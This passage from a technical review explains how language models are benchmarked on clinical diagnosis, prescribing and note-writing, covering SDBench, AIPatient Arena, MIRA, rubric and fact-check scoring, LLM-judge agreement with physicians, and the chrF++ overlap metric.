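|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.820 | 0.627 | 0.520 | 0.486 | 0.264 | 0.133 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.657 | 0.467 | 0.435 | 0.375 | 0.169 | 0.123 |
| Mistral-v2-7b | 0.637 | 0.426 | 0.448 | 0.222 | 0.066 | 0.056 |
| LLaMA-2-7b | 0.395 | 0.319 | 0.304 | 0.169 | 0.066 | 0.065 |

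GPT-4's well-known drop in accuracy, from 0.820 on written cases to 0.627 in conversation, was measured with four answer options. Removing the options from the written cases lowered its accuracy more, by 33 points compared with 19. A model can use the options to decide what to look for, and a blind guess is right a quarter of the time, so LLaMA-2's 0.319 in conversation is not far above chance.

The cases caused part of the drop. Their writers designed them for use with answer options, and medical experts found that some of the skin cases fitted several diagnoses without the options. The models did better when Johri and colleagues counted only the cases with a single possible diagnosis. But ambiguity probably doesn't explain the whole drop, because dermatologists scored 86% on the skin cases with options and 87% without.

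Johri and colleagues also tested whether the models had trouble combining facts from different parts of a conversation. They put what the patient had revealed into a single paragraph and asked for the diagnosis again. With four answer options, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 0.627 to 0.669, recovering about a fifth of the 19-point loss. Most of the remaining loss was presumably due to information that GPT-4 never obtained. Without answer options, its gain was not statistically significant.

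An LLM judge marked the open-ended answers by checking whether two disease names were equivalent. Its marks matched those of medical experts 93.35% of the time. When a model's accuracy is only 26%, wrong marks in 6 or 7% of cases could shift the score noticeably if most of them were too lenient or most were too strict.

All four models date from 2023 or earlier, and newer ones do much better at open-ended diagnosis. AIPatient Arena (June 2026) uses cases from real hospital records and gives no answer options. Claude 4.6 Sonnet scored 62.4% on it, GPT-5 61.5% and GPT-5.5 61.1%, while GPT-4o, from 2024, scored 46.2% on the same cases. The top five models were within two points of each other, too close to rank reliably with 442 hospital admissions. These scores aren't directly comparable with CRAFT-MD's because the cases differ. *Hx2Dx* found that the gap between written cases and conversations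 persists in models from late 2026.

### Microsoft's benchmark: accuracy and the cost of tests

A doctor model can raise its accuracy by ordering every test available. Nori and colleagues discourage this by reporting the cost of the tests alongside accuracy. Their benchmark, SDBench, uses 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, published between 2017 and 2025, which the journal chose for their difficulty and teaching value.

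The doctor model starts with a two- or three-sentence summary of the case. It can ask questions, order tests, or commit to a diagnosis, which it can do only once. Another language model, the gatekeeper, has the complete case, including the diagnosis, and reveals only what the doctor model asks for. Physicians checked 508 of the gatekeeper's replies for leaks. They flagged eight as potentially problematic but decided that none had given the diagnosis away.

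A language model prices each test by translating the order into American billing codes and looking them up in a large US health system's 2023 price list. This worked for more than 98% of tests, and a language model estimated the price of the others. Each visit to a doctor adds $300. A series of questions counts as one visit until the doctor model orders a test, so ten questions in a row cost $300, but three rounds of questions with tests in between cost $900 plus the price of the tests. This rewards a model for taking a thorough history before it orders tests.

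Microsoft also built its own system for the task, the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), in which one language model plays a panel of five doctors. The first keeps a list of the three most likely diagnoses with their probabilities, and the second chooses the tests. The third argues against the leading diagnosis, the fourth looks for cheaper tests, and the fifth checks the panel's work.

| Who made the diagnosis | Accuracy | Average cost per case |
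|---|---|---|
| 21 physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, limited budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, no budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, several panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

With a budget, MAI-DxO matched o3's accuracy for less than a third of the cost. For example, one patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had swallowed hand sanitizer. On its own, o3 suspected antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain scan among other tests, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. MAI-DxO considered poisons available in the hospital, asked the patient about hand sanitizer, and confirmed the diagnosis with a blood test, for a total of $795.

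The comparison with physicians is much less informative than the comparison between models. Seventeen of the 21 physicians worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists, with a median of 12 years' experience. They used the same gatekeeper through a text chat, with no limit on time or tests. But they couldn't use search engines, language models or other online sources, partly because the original cases are online. In their normal work they could look things up, ask a colleague, and refer a patient this puzzling to a specialist. They also saw only the 56 newest cases, while the table gives the AI systems' results for all 304. The AI systems tended to do better on the newest cases, so this difference doesn't favour them.

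MAI-DxO was therefore about four times as accurate as generalists working alone and without references, on cases chosen for their difficulty. Nori and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They add that none of the patients was healthy or had a harmless complaint, so the benchmark can't measure how often a system diagnoses a disease that isn't there.

Another concern is that o3 graded answers from MAI-DxO, which also ran on o3. In-house physicians checked this by grading 56 of MAI-DxO's diagnoses and 56 from the human physicians. They disagreed with o3 in five of the 112 cases, and in four of those they considered its grade too strict. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and has a maximum of 1, was 0.70 for MAI-DxO's answers and 0.87 for the humans'. These results show no sign that o3 favoured MAI-DxO, although the sample is small and the graders worked for Microsoft.

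Those figures come from the 2025 paper, and a peer-reviewed version has since appeared. In October 2026, *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*, in International Business Times UK, reported that MAI-DxO was more accurate than generalist physicians and had lower estimated test costs on two sets of cases, again in simulations.

### Scoring the prescriptions

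Treatment is harder to score than diagnosis because a patient may need several drugs, and more than one combination may be reasonable. AIPatient Arena calculates a score for each case from three counts: correct recommendations (true positives, $TP$), incorrect recommendations (false positives, $FP$), and missing essential drugs (false negatives, $FN$).

$$\text{Precision}_i = \frac{TP_i}{TP_i + FP_i} \qquad \text{Recall}_i = \frac{TP_i}{TP_i + FN_i}$$

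$$F1_i = \frac{2 \cdot \text{Precision}_i \cdot \text{Recall}_i}{\text{Precision}_i + \text{Recall}_i}$$

Precision is the share of recommended drugs that are correct (the true positives), and recall is the share of needed drugs that the model recommended. A drug outside the reference list can count as correct if it is a reasonable and safe alternative. F1 combines precision and recall and is high only if both are high. The benchmark averages F1 over all cases.

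Suppose the reference list for the man with the inferior STEMI is aspirin, ticagrelor, heparin and atorvastatin. The doctor model recommends aspirin, ticagrelor, atorvastatin and nitroglycerin. His blood pressure is already low, and nitroglycerin could lower it dangerously. Three drugs are true positives, nitroglycerin is a false positive and heparin is a false negative, so precision, recall and F1 are all 0.75. F1 would be the same if the model had recommended an unnecessary antacid instead of nitroglycerin.

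Niu and colleagues therefore report two more figures. The unsafe rate is the share of cases with at least one unsafe use of a drug. The mismatch rate is the average share of recommended drugs with no clear connection to the diagnosis.

Models with higher F1 scores did not always make safer recommendations. F1 ranged from 0.278 for GPT-4o to 0.341 for Qwen3.5. MedGemma, a medical model from Google, had the second-highest F1 at 0.327, but it made an unsafe recommendation in 39% of cases, more than any other model. GPT-5 had a lower F1 of 0.291 but made an unsafe recommendation in only about 9% of cases.

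All the F1 scores are low, and the reference lists may be partly responsible. The lists come from the discharge summaries of intensive-care patients treated at a Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012, but the doctor model is told that it works in an outpatient clinic and has at most 15 turns. A sensible prescription in that setting could differ a lot from what the patient took home after intensive care, so the scores are more useful for comparing models than for judging how well any of them prescribes.

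### The "continue home meds" dispute

MIRA is a system built on GPT-4o that works inside a simulated hospital record, where it questions a simulated patient, orders tests, prescribes drugs and admits the patient. Kather and colleagues tested it on 574 emergency cases with eight diagnoses, from appendicitis to pancreatic cancer (*Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents*, 2026). Physicians worked through 311 of the same cases. The Decoder reported in *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies* that MIRA outperformed the doctors in diagnosing conditions such as pancreatic cancer and pneumonia, even though its base model was already out of date.

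One task was to find out which drugs the patients already took at home and record them. In the first version of the manuscript, MIRA matched 94.6% of these drugs and the physicians 5.1%. In the journal's published *Peer Review File*, an anonymous reviewer, Referee #1, objected to this result. MIRA was instructed to list every drug, but physicians could write "continue home meds", a normal clinical shorthand that scored zero. The referee concluded that the gap measured compliance with an instruction, not clinical competence.

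Kather and colleagues replied that they had asked the physicians to prescribe the drugs, not just defer the task. But they agreed that the shorthand is common in emergency departments and rescored it as a full match. Most of the gap remained. In the published supplement, MIRA's recall is 95.2%, against 12.5% for four board-certified physicians and about 18% for six physicians of mixed experience. Apart from the shorthand, the physicians' lists were mostly incomplete.

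Referee #1 also asked for precision, since recall doesn't penalise a system for adding drugs that the patient never took. The researchers resisted at first because an emergency patient needs new drugs for the acute illness, and comparing these with the list of home drugs would make correct treatment look like an error. When the referee asked again, the researchers checked the additional drugs by hand, set aside the justified new treatments and calculated precision for the rest. Precision was between 98.9% and 99.6% for MIRA and both groups of physicians.

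In their second reply, Kather and colleagues accepted that the task measures how complete the documentation is, not clinical performance. They moved the task to the supplement, where they warn against reading it as proof that AI is superior. They attributed the physicians' short lists to emergency doctors treating the acute problem first and often leaving the full drug list to someone else, and cited a study in which a good medication history took a median of 24 minutes. Their explanation is plausible but untested. A simple test would be to tell the physicians that nobody else will complete the list.

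In the second round of the review file, Referee #1 wrote that the board-certified physicians differed from the hospital record in 11.5% of decisions, even after the rescoring. This figure is confusing because the published recall of 12.5% means that the physicians left out nearly nine drugs in ten.

The referee had a similar complaint about procedures such as operations, because MIRA got credit for every match and no penalty for unnecessary requests. Kather and colleagues added precision here too, as well as a measure based on the Tversky index:

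$$T = \frac{TP}{TP + \alpha\, FP + \beta\, FN}$$

F1 is the case where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both one half, so unnecessary and missing items count equally. For procedures, Kather and colleagues gave unnecessary requests twice the weight of missing ones. MIRA still came closer to the hospital record than either group of physicians did. Because the same operation can have several codes, they used an LLM to judge which codes were equivalent. A surgeon checked its judgments and agreed with all of them.

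Agreement with the hospital record isn't always a good standard. Some of MIRA's cases date back to 2008, and the antibiotics doctors chose then may no longer be right. For new treatments, Kather and colleagues compared prescriptions with current guidelines, and a physician separately reviewed more than 450 of MIRA's medication orders for errors and safety. Google's researchers took a similar approach with AMIE. According to Nature Asia (2026), AMIE's treatments and tests were more precise than physicians' and agreed better with guidelines, and AMIE also did better on the difficult questions in a new benchmark of reasoning about medicines.

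MIRA and SDBench also differ in how they handle tests that the doctor model orders but the real patient never had. MIRA gets the reply "N/A". Nori and colleagues tried something similar and found that it discouraged valid lines of reasoning and hinted at which tests mattered, so SDBench's gatekeeper invents a plausible result. Kather and colleagues object that invented results are very hard to check in patients with several illnesses who may take more than 20 drugs. Both problems can affect the final diagnosis.

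### What accuracy leaves out

Accuracy gives every wrong diagnosis the same score. If one doctor model tells the man with the inferior STEMI that he has heartburn and another says unstable angina, both score zero. The heartburn diagnosis might send him home, while the angina diagnosis would get him to a hospital, where an ECG would probably correct the mistake. Microsoft's five-point scale distinguishes such errors, and its lowest grade is for diagnoses that would likely lead to harmful care. But once the researchers apply the cut-off, a 1 and a 3 count the same.

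AIPatient Arena keeps more of this information in a second score, for diagnosis and reasoning together. The score starts at 5, and GPT-5, as the judge, subtracts points for each fault. In one published example, the patient was a 71-year-old man with chest pain and breathlessness. The doctor model's diagnosis was plausible but didn't match the reference. Plain accuracy would record only that the answer was wrong, but here the model lost 1 point for the mismatch. It lost 0.5 for concentrating on heart failure and barely exploring a heart attack, a lung clot or pneumonia, and another 0.5 for assuming that a patient without swollen legs can't have fluid overload. It also lost 0.25 for ignoring details of the chest pain and 0.25 for poor reasoning, leaving a score of 2.5.

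This score is useful alongside accuracy but is a poor replacement for it, because a completely wrong diagnosis lowers it by at most 1.5 of the 5 points. A model can therefore be wrong and still do fairly well if its reasoning is coherent. GPT-4o scored slightly higher than Claude 4.0 Sonnet, 2.69 to 2.63, although its accuracy was five percentage points lower.

Accuracy also doesn't measure whether the doctor model asked the right questions, since a model can guess correctly after a poor interview or miss a rare disease despite asking good questions. Medical experts read 45 of GPT-4's conversations in CRAFT-MD and judged that it had taken a complete history in 71% of them. The experts could name a single most likely diagnosis in only 53% of the conversations, based on what the patient had revealed, so GPT-4 stopped almost half of them before the evidence pointed clearly to one disease.

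To examine the effect of the interview, Niu and colleagues selected 190 cases in which the conversations contained enough evidence for a correct diagnosis. All 12 models scored 0.15 to 0.28 points higher for diagnosis and reasoning on these cases than on the full set, though some of the gain may be because the cases were easier. Scores for medication safety and justification barely changed, so a better interview alone probably wouldn't fix the prescribing.

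Finally, accuracy doesn't measure how sure the model was. Suppose two doctor models both wrongly diagnose heartburn, one with 90% confidence and the other with 40% confidence and a recommendation for an immediate ECG. One way to distinguish them is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. The outcome is 1 if the diagnosis is correct and 0 if it is wrong, so a lower score is better. The confident model gets $0.9^2 = 0.81$ and the hesitant one $0.4^2 = 0.16$. CRAFT-MD, AIPatient Arena and SDBench all score a final diagnosis without a probability, so the Brier score can't be calculated from their results. MAI-DxO keeps probabilities for its leading diagnoses while it works, but SDBench scores only its final diagnosis.

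## Scoring the clinical note with rubrics and fact checks

Ruth Adler's note has the right diagnosis but leaves out her sore calf and includes an invented family history. The two main ways to score such faults are to grade the note with a rubric and to check it fact by fact.

### What two published rubrics reward

Chen and colleagues print both rubrics they use to score note quality. The first, IDEA, focuses on clinical reasoning and is based on a tool that Baker and colleagues published in 2015 for marking medical students' hospital admission notes. Each of its 20 items is worth three or four points. Seven items on the diagnosis, worth 24 points in total, cover whether it is complete, what evidence supports it, and how well the note deals with the alternatives. The history is worth 21 points, the examination and the plan are worth 7 each, and three items on overall skill are worth 9 in total.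 The judge also deducts two points for every internal contradiction.

For example, one item gives full marks for listing at least three relevant alternative diagnoses in order of likelihood. Adler's note mentions only a heart attack, so it would get 1 point out of 3. The items add up to 68 points, but some published averages are above 70, so Chen and colleagues presumably convert the total to a percentage.

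The second rubric follows the four parts of the SOAP note and adds up to 100. It comes from China's national assessment of doctors finishing residency training.

| Part | Points | Largest items |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective | 25 | Separate description of each problem (5), symptoms and their course (5), lifestyle and social factors (5) |
| Objective | 15 | Physical examination (8), test results (5) |
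| Assessment | 25 | Risk factors and other health problems (10), diagnoses (4), evidence for the diagnoses (4) |
| Plan | 35 | Non-drug treatment (15), drugs or surgery (10), further tests (6), follow-up (4) |

These weights would suit a family doctor treating diabetes or high blood pressure better than an emergency doctor treating a clot in the lung. Diet, exercise and other non-drug treatments can earn 15 points, while a correct primary diagnosis earns 2. The evidence for the diagnosis can earn 4 more, but at most 1 if the diagnosis is wrong.

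On the most lenient reading, a note with the wrong diagnosis can therefore still score 95 out of 100. But other items also depend on the diagnosis. Drug treatment has to match the diagnoses, and it's unclear from the rubric whether that means the ones in the note or the correct ones. A very strict judge might give no points for risk factors, complications, further tests, treatment and follow-up, because they all relate to the wrong disease. The maximum would then be 45, with 40 of those points coming from the Subjective and Objective parts.

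Suppose another doctor model interviews Adler, never orders the CT scan, and attributes her pain to a viral infection of the lung's lining. Its plan includes painkillers, rest, breathing exercises and a check-up in a week, with a guideline reference for each. A lenient judge takes off 5 or 6 points for the wrong diagnosis. The first doctor model's note has the right diagnosis but loses at least 9 points for omitting non-drug treatment and 4 for omitting follow-up. The second model's note could therefore score higher, even though its plan would send Adler home with a clot in her lung.

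IDEA penalises a wrong primary diagnosis more heavily. The note loses 4 of the 68 points directly, and another 7 if the judge also treats the evidence and reasoning as incorrect, for a combined loss of 16% of the total. Even so, neither score can replace diagnostic accuracy.

Neither rubric has an item for unsupported statements. Chen and colleagues also list 18 codes for labelling errors, such as a negative finding that the note records as positive, but none for a fact that nobody mentioned. The SOAP rubric gives up to 2 points for recording hereditary disease in the family and none if the note doesn't mention it, so the made-up line about clots might even raise the score of Adler's note.

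A model can also gain points if its instructions resemble the rubric. Chen and colleagues built Aegle, a system of cooperating language models, and instructed it to cover risk factors, treatment adherence and family support, which all earn points in the SOAP rubric. The paper prints only Aegle's prompts, so readers can't tell whether the other models received similar instructions.

### One rubric for all notes, or one for each case

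Clinicians rated each other's notes long before language models wrote any. In the widely used Physician Documentation Quality Instrument (PDQI-9), a clinician rates a note from 1 to 5 on nine qualities, such as accuracy and thoroughness. A related 2025 instrument, PDSQI-9, is meant for summaries that language models write.

The nine general items in PDQI-9 fit any note, but each rater has to decide what "thorough" means for a particular patient. Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*, cite a study by Walker and colleagues in which emergency department raters using PDQI-9 had near-zero agreement, and suggest that the items may measure different things in different settings.

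Their alternative is a separate rubric for each case. Twenty clinicians wrote rubrics for 823 excerpts from consultations, most of them real. Each rubric is a list of criteria with weights. For Adler, one criterion might reward mentioning the sore calf and carry a weight of 5, while another might reward a concise description of the pain and carry a weight of 2. An LLM judge decides how well the note meets each criterion, and the score is the weighted average:

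$$S = 100 \times \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight of criterion $i$, and $s_i$ is the judge's mark for it, from 0 to 1.

Before writing a rubric, the clinician picked the best and the worst of three to five notes on the case. The judge scored both notes three times with the new rubric. Shah and colleagues accepted the rubric only if the best note's lowest score was above the worst note's highest. Of 5,797 rubrics, 3,060 passed, and the study used 1,646 of them. The median gap between the best and the worst note was about 83%, partly because the test had already removed the rubrics that couldn't separate the two notes.

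OpenAI's o3 also wrote a rubric for each case, at about $0.02 compared with $29.50 for a clinician's. To compare the rubrics, the researchers used each one to rank the same ten notes on a case, then calculated Kendall's tau between the rankings. Kendall's tau is the share of pairs of notes that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The researchers repeated this for seven versions of Hyperscribe, the note-writing system of the company that funded the study.

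| Notes from | Two clinicians' rubrics | A clinician's and o3's rubric |
|---|---|---|
| First four versions | 0.47 to 0.57 | 0.34 to 0.44 |
| Last three versions | 0.38 to 0.43 | 0.42 to 0.46 |

A tau of 0.42 means that the two rankings put about 71% of the pairs in the same order, ignoring ties. For the later versions, o3's rubrics agreed with a clinician's at least as well as a second clinician's did. The notes had improved by then, with median scores rising from about 84% to 95%, and ten nearly perfect notes are hard to rank. Shah and colleagues call this ceiling compression and think it is why the clinicians' rubrics agreed less.

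The study also credits better rubrics from o3, which is less convincing. It reports 823 of these rubrics, one for each case, so it apparently used the same rubrics throughout and only the notes changed. An LLM judge did all the scoring, so the study compares rubrics written by different authors but can't show whether the judge applies a rubric as a physician would.

### Checking the note fact by fact

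In a fact check, a language model first splits a text into short statements that each contain one fact. An evaluator, usually another language model, then decides for each fact whether a second text supports it. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *DOCLENS*, use this method to compare a model's note with a reference note. They calculate two shares:

$$\text{Claim recall} = \frac{\text{facts in the reference note that the model's note supports}}{\text{all facts in the reference note}}$$

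$$\text{Claim precision} = \frac{\text{facts in the model's note that the reference note supports}}{\text{all facts in the model's note}}$$

Omissions lower the recall, and unsupported statements lower the precision. So do true but unimportant details, because the reference note leaves them out.

Suppose ten facts about Adler's symptoms and test results came up in the consultation. Her doctor model's note includes nine of them, leaving out the sore calf, and adds the invented family history. The reference note includes all ten, plus the hormone tablets and the penicillin allergy. This example omits the Assessment and Plan to keep the numbers simple.

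| Question | Count | Result |
|---|---|---|
| How much of the reference note is in the model's note? | 9 of 12 | 75% |
| How much of the consultation is in the model's note? | 9 of 10 | 90% |
| How much of the model's note does the consultation support? | 9 of 10 | 90% |

The 15-point gap between the first two results comes from the interview, which covered neither the tablets nor the allergy. A benchmark that uses both comparisons could therefore distinguish a poor interview from a poorly written note.

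DocLens uses citations to check the note against the transcript. The model has to cite the lines of the conversation that support each statement in its note. *Citation recall* is the share of statements that their cited lines fully support, and *citation precision* is the share of citations that are needed. If a statement cites three lines and only two are needed, its citation precision is two thirds.

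Deciding whether one text supports one fact is a fairly small task, and even the older models that Xie and colleagues used as evaluators did it well. GPT-4 was correct on about 92% of a standard set of medical sentence pairs, and the much smaller Mistral on about 87%. Medical experts also compared pairs of notes, and DocLens matched their preferences much better than older metrics did. The experts saw only pairs on which two metrics disagreed, which saves work but makes the difference between the metrics look larger than it would on ordinary pairs.

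### Which facts matter

DocLens counts every fact equally, so leaving out a patient's holiday plans costs as much as leaving out a low blood count. Schumacher, Rosenthal and colleagues (2023), in *MED-OMIT*, weight each omission by its effect on the diagnosis. Their method covers the Subjective part of the note and has five steps, all carried out by a language model:

1. List the facts in the conversation.
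2. Find the ones that are missing from the note. A fact counts as missing if any part of it is, such as "severe" in "severe pain".
3. Name up to ten diagnoses that could explain the conversation.
4. Sort the facts by their importance for these diagnoses. Leaving out a critical fact costs 1 point, an important one 0.5 and any other 0.1.
5. Group the facts that support or contradict a diagnosis for the same underlying reason. In a group of $n$ facts, each is worth $1/n$.

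The penalty for a missing fact is the larger of its values from the last two steps, and the note's score is the sum of the penalties. In one example, a 49-year-old woman feels tired and dizzy, and the note leaves out five facts. The penalty is 1 for her low haemoglobin, 0.5 for her slightly reduced heart function, and 0.1 each for her trip to Vermont, the two cheeseburgers she ate on the way and the absence of breathing trouble, so the note scores 1.8.

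The fifth step gives full weight to a fact that is the only clue to a disease, even if the fact looks trivial. If Lyme disease were on the list of diagnoses and the Vermont trip were the only fact that pointed to it, a note that left out the trip would lose a full point. A note that left out Adler's sore calf would probably lose a full point too, since nothing else she said suggests a clot in the leg. If she had also mentioned swelling there, each fact would be worth half a point in this step.

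The drawback is that with ten possible diagnoses, many minor facts may each be the only support for an unlikely one. A note that omits several of these facts could score worse than one that omits the low haemoglobin. Schumacher and colleagues report that three doctors who checked 330 facts from 60 conversations broadly agreed with the method.

Kalavantavanich, Ponarchar and colleagues (2026), in *ASCRIBE*, sort facts into six levels that they designed with physicians. The top three are facts that affect the diagnosis, those that affect the treatment, and those that every record must contain, such as allergies and smoking. Below them come facts that are useful at the next visit, facts that may be useful one day, and irrelevant facts. Their metrics include the share of all facts from the transcript that the note contains, the same share for the top three levels only, and the share of the note's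 statements that the transcript supports.

In one study, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote notes from transcripts of 44 real consultations at a Thai clinic. Each model wrote notes with a standard prompt and with the ASCRIBE prompt, which tells the model to list the facts and rate their significance before it writes.

| Model and prompt | Statements supported | All facts covered | Important facts covered |
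|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, standard | 86.6% | 51.6% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, ASCRIBE | 89.2% | 58.4% | 67.9% |
| GPT-5.4, standard | 92.5% | 55.7% | 64.3% |
| GPT-5.4, ASCRIBE | 98.3% | 62.6% | 74.6% |

Many of the facts don't belong in a note, so the low coverage of all facts is not alarming. The last column is more worrying, since even the best notes seem to miss a quarter of the important facts. Some of that quarter may reflect ordinary medical brevity, because a fact counts as covered only if the note contains all of it. Kalavantavanich and colleagues give no comparable figures for the notes that the clinic's physicians wrote.

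The study also shows that a fact check needs both counts, because a model can keep its errors down by writing very little. The researchers trained a small open-weight model, Gemma-4-E4B, to match the wording of reference notes. The transcripts supported 87.9% of its statements, slightly more than for Gemini with the standard prompt, but its notes covered only 40.3% of the important facts. When the researchers rewarded the same model for completeness and factual support, among other things, it covered 77.9% of the important facts, more than GPT-5.4. They caution that this version was scored partly on qualities it had been trained to improve, so its lead may not mean that physicians would prefer its notes.

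### Grading errors by possible harm

A fact's importance to the diagnosis is only a rough guide to the harm an error about it could do. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025), doctors judged the harm directly. GPT-4 wrote notes from 25 transcripts of mock primary care consultations, in 18 experiments with different prompts and procedures. Two doctors checked every sentence of the notes for statements the transcript didn't support, and every sentence of the transcripts for relevant information the note left out. A senior clinician settled disagreements. An error was *major* if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

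| | Unsupported statements | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
| Errors | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Major errors | 84 (44% of errors) | 286 (16.7% of errors) |
| Major errors per note | 0.19 | 0.64 |

The notes studied by Asgari and colleagues contained more than three times as many major omissions as major unsupported statements. They stress that an unsupported statement was much more likely to be major than an omission, but omissions were far more common. A benchmark that checks only for hallucinations would therefore miss most of the serious errors in these notes.

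The 1.47% is the share of sentences that contain hallucinations, although Shah and colleagues cite it as the share of summaries. A note had 29 sentences on average, so there were about two hallucinated sentences for every five notes. Choices such as whether to count sentences or summaries probably explain part of the range in published hallucination rates, which runs from 1.47% to 61.6% according to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summaries. The checklist also cites a review of 30 such studies, only one of which had analysed the risk to patients.

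For the major errors, Asgari and colleagues also estimated risk on two scales based on safety rules for medical devices. One scale covers how often the error occurs, from under 1% of the time to over 90%, and the other covers its worst consequence, from a brief upset to the death of several patients. With these scales, an invented drug dose counts for more than an invented hobby, which isn't possible with either of Chen and colleagues' rubrics.

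The averages mix results from good and bad prompts, so they don't describe any single system. One of the best prompts led to 1 major unsupported statement and 10 major omissions in 25 notes. In another experiment, GPT-4 reduced the transcript to a list of facts and then wrote the note from that list, which led to 25 major unsupported statements and 47 major omissions. The ASCRIBE prompt also starts with a list of facts, but it improved the notes. This may be because the newer models make better lists, or because they still have access to the transcript while writing.

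Clinicians make similar mistakes. Those who wrote notes from transcripts made slightly more unsupported statements than GPT-4 but had fewer omissions. The researchers all worked for Tortus AI and used the company's own baseline prompts and platform for marking errors. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the error rates are a poor guide to current models, but the method of grading errors works for any model.

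### Does the judge mark like a physician?

Chen and colleagues use GPT-4o-mini as their judge. To check its scores, they sampled 50 cases from each of their two datasets and collected the notes that DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-4o and Qwen3-Max wrote for them, 150 notes per dataset. Licensed physicians scored these notes with the same rubrics. Their scores correlated most strongly with the judge's on IDEA (0.86 in one dataset and 0.84 in the other) and least strongly on the readability rubric (0.66 and 0.63).

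These correlations are probably higher than they would be for the notes of a single model, because they pool notes from three models that differ in average quality. If a judge scored Qwen3-Max's notes higher than GPT-4o's overall, as the physicians did, its scores would correlate with theirs across the pool even if it couldn't tell a good note from a bad one by the same model.

The published averages allow a rough estimate of this effect. The judge's average IDEA scores on the first dataset were 61.8 for Qwen3-Max, 50.5 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 41.1 for GPT-4o. The variance between these three averages, $B$, is about 72. The variance among the notes of one model, $W$, is about 87. If the physicians' scores had the same averages and the same spread, the correlation in the pool would be

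$$r_{\text{pooled}} = \frac{B + r_{\text{within}}\,W}{B + W}$$

where $r_{\text{within}}$ is the correlation among the notes of a single model. With $r_{\text{within}} = 0$, the useless judge, the pooled correlation is still 0.45. The reported 0.86 corresponds to about 0.75 within a model. That is still a good result, and for ranking the three models the pooled figure is not misleading. The lower figure matters more for judging single notes or for finding the cases on which a model does badly. Chen and colleagues don't report how well the physicians agreed with each other, so it is unclear how much better a judge could do.

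A judge's scores can also correlate highly with physicians' scores without matching them. If physicians give three notes 60, 70 and 80 points and the judge gives them 40, 50 and 60, the correlation is a perfect 1. But with a pass mark of 55, the judge would fail two notes that the physicians would pass.

*MedCaseAgent* (2026), a study of case reports on rare diseases, therefore reports agreement separately. Five clinicians made 30 assessments of reports on ten hospital cases, and an LLM judge scored the same reports. The clinician's and the judge's scores were at most two points apart in 23 of the 30 pairs for factual accuracy and in 26 for omissions. How good that is depends on the scale, since on a five-point scale a score of 3 is within two points of every possible score. The study also reports a weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large differences more, and an intraclass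 correlation for absolute agreement, which falls when one rater is consistently stricter than the other.

ASCRIBE's judges seem to be stricter than physicians. Kalavantavanich and colleagues had a physician repeat the judges' checks for 23 consultations. Agreement was substantial, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.76 for whether a note contained a fact and 0.70 for whether the transcript supported a statement. When the first judge found a fact in a note, the physician nearly always agreed (98.4%), but the judge found only 82.4% of the facts that the physician found. With the overall agreement of 88.3%, these figures imply that the physician found about 62% of the facts in the notes and the judge about 52%. By the same calculation, the physician accepted about 79% of the statements as supported and the second judge about 72%.

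The published coverage of important facts may therefore be several percentage points too low, which would explain part of the quarter that GPT-5.4 was scored as missing. But another physician might have been stricter, and the researchers couldn't measure how much physicians differ because they used only one.

A judge may also favour notes that resemble its own. In Schumacher and colleagues' comparison, GPT-4 was the judge and its own notes scored highest, narrowly ahead of GPT-4o's. The researchers warn that the difference is probably insignificant and may be due to the choice of judge. The same bias is possible in ASCRIBE, where both judges are OpenAI models and GPT-5.4 did better than Gemini 3.1 Pro with every prompt. Neither study had a judge from another company score the same notes, which would be a simple test for this bias. Chen and colleagues' results show no sign of a strong preference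 for models from the same family, since GPT-4o-mini gave GPT-4o the lowest average IDEA score of the three models in the physician check.

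## Scoring the note by text overlap with chrF++

Chen and colleagues report the overlap metric chrF++ alongside their rubrics. Unlike a fact check, it doesn't require anyone to decide whether a note supports a statement. It is fast and costs almost nothing to run, but it doesn't account for what the words mean.

### From translation to clinical notes

Maja Popović, a researcher in machine translation, published chrF in 2015 and an extended version, chrF++, in 2017. Developers of translation systems want to score thousands of sentences after every change, so they use automatic metrics to compare the output with a human translation. Many older metrics compared whole words. In languages such as Russian, where a noun's ending changes with its role in the sentence, a translation with the right noun but the wrong ending would get no credit for that word. chrF compares short runs of characters,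 so it gives credit for the part of the word that is right.

The calculation has four steps:

1. List every run of one character in the reference and in the text to be scored, then every run of two characters, and so on up to six. Spaces don't count. The runs of two characters in "pain" are "pa", "ai" and "in".
2. List the single words and the pairs of neighbouring words in both texts. This makes eight pairs of lists, six for characters and two for words.
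3. For each pair of lists, count the shared entries. If "en" occurs twice in one text and once in the other, it counts once.
4. Calculate precision and recall for each pair of lists, average them, and combine the two averages.

If the reference list has $r_n$ entries, the list for the scored text has $h_n$, and they share $m_n$, the averages are

$$P = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{n=1}^{8}\frac{m_n}{h_n} \qquad R = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{n=1}^{8}\frac{m_n}{r_n}$$

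and the score is

$$\text{chrF++} = (1+\beta^2)\,\frac{P \cdot R}{\beta^2 P + R} = \frac{5PR}{4P + R} \quad \text{for } \beta = 2$$

chrF++ combines precision and recall as F1 does, but gives recall more weight. Leaving out text that is in the reference therefore lowers the score more than adding text that isn't. Some papers report the score from 0 to 1, and others multiply it by 100.

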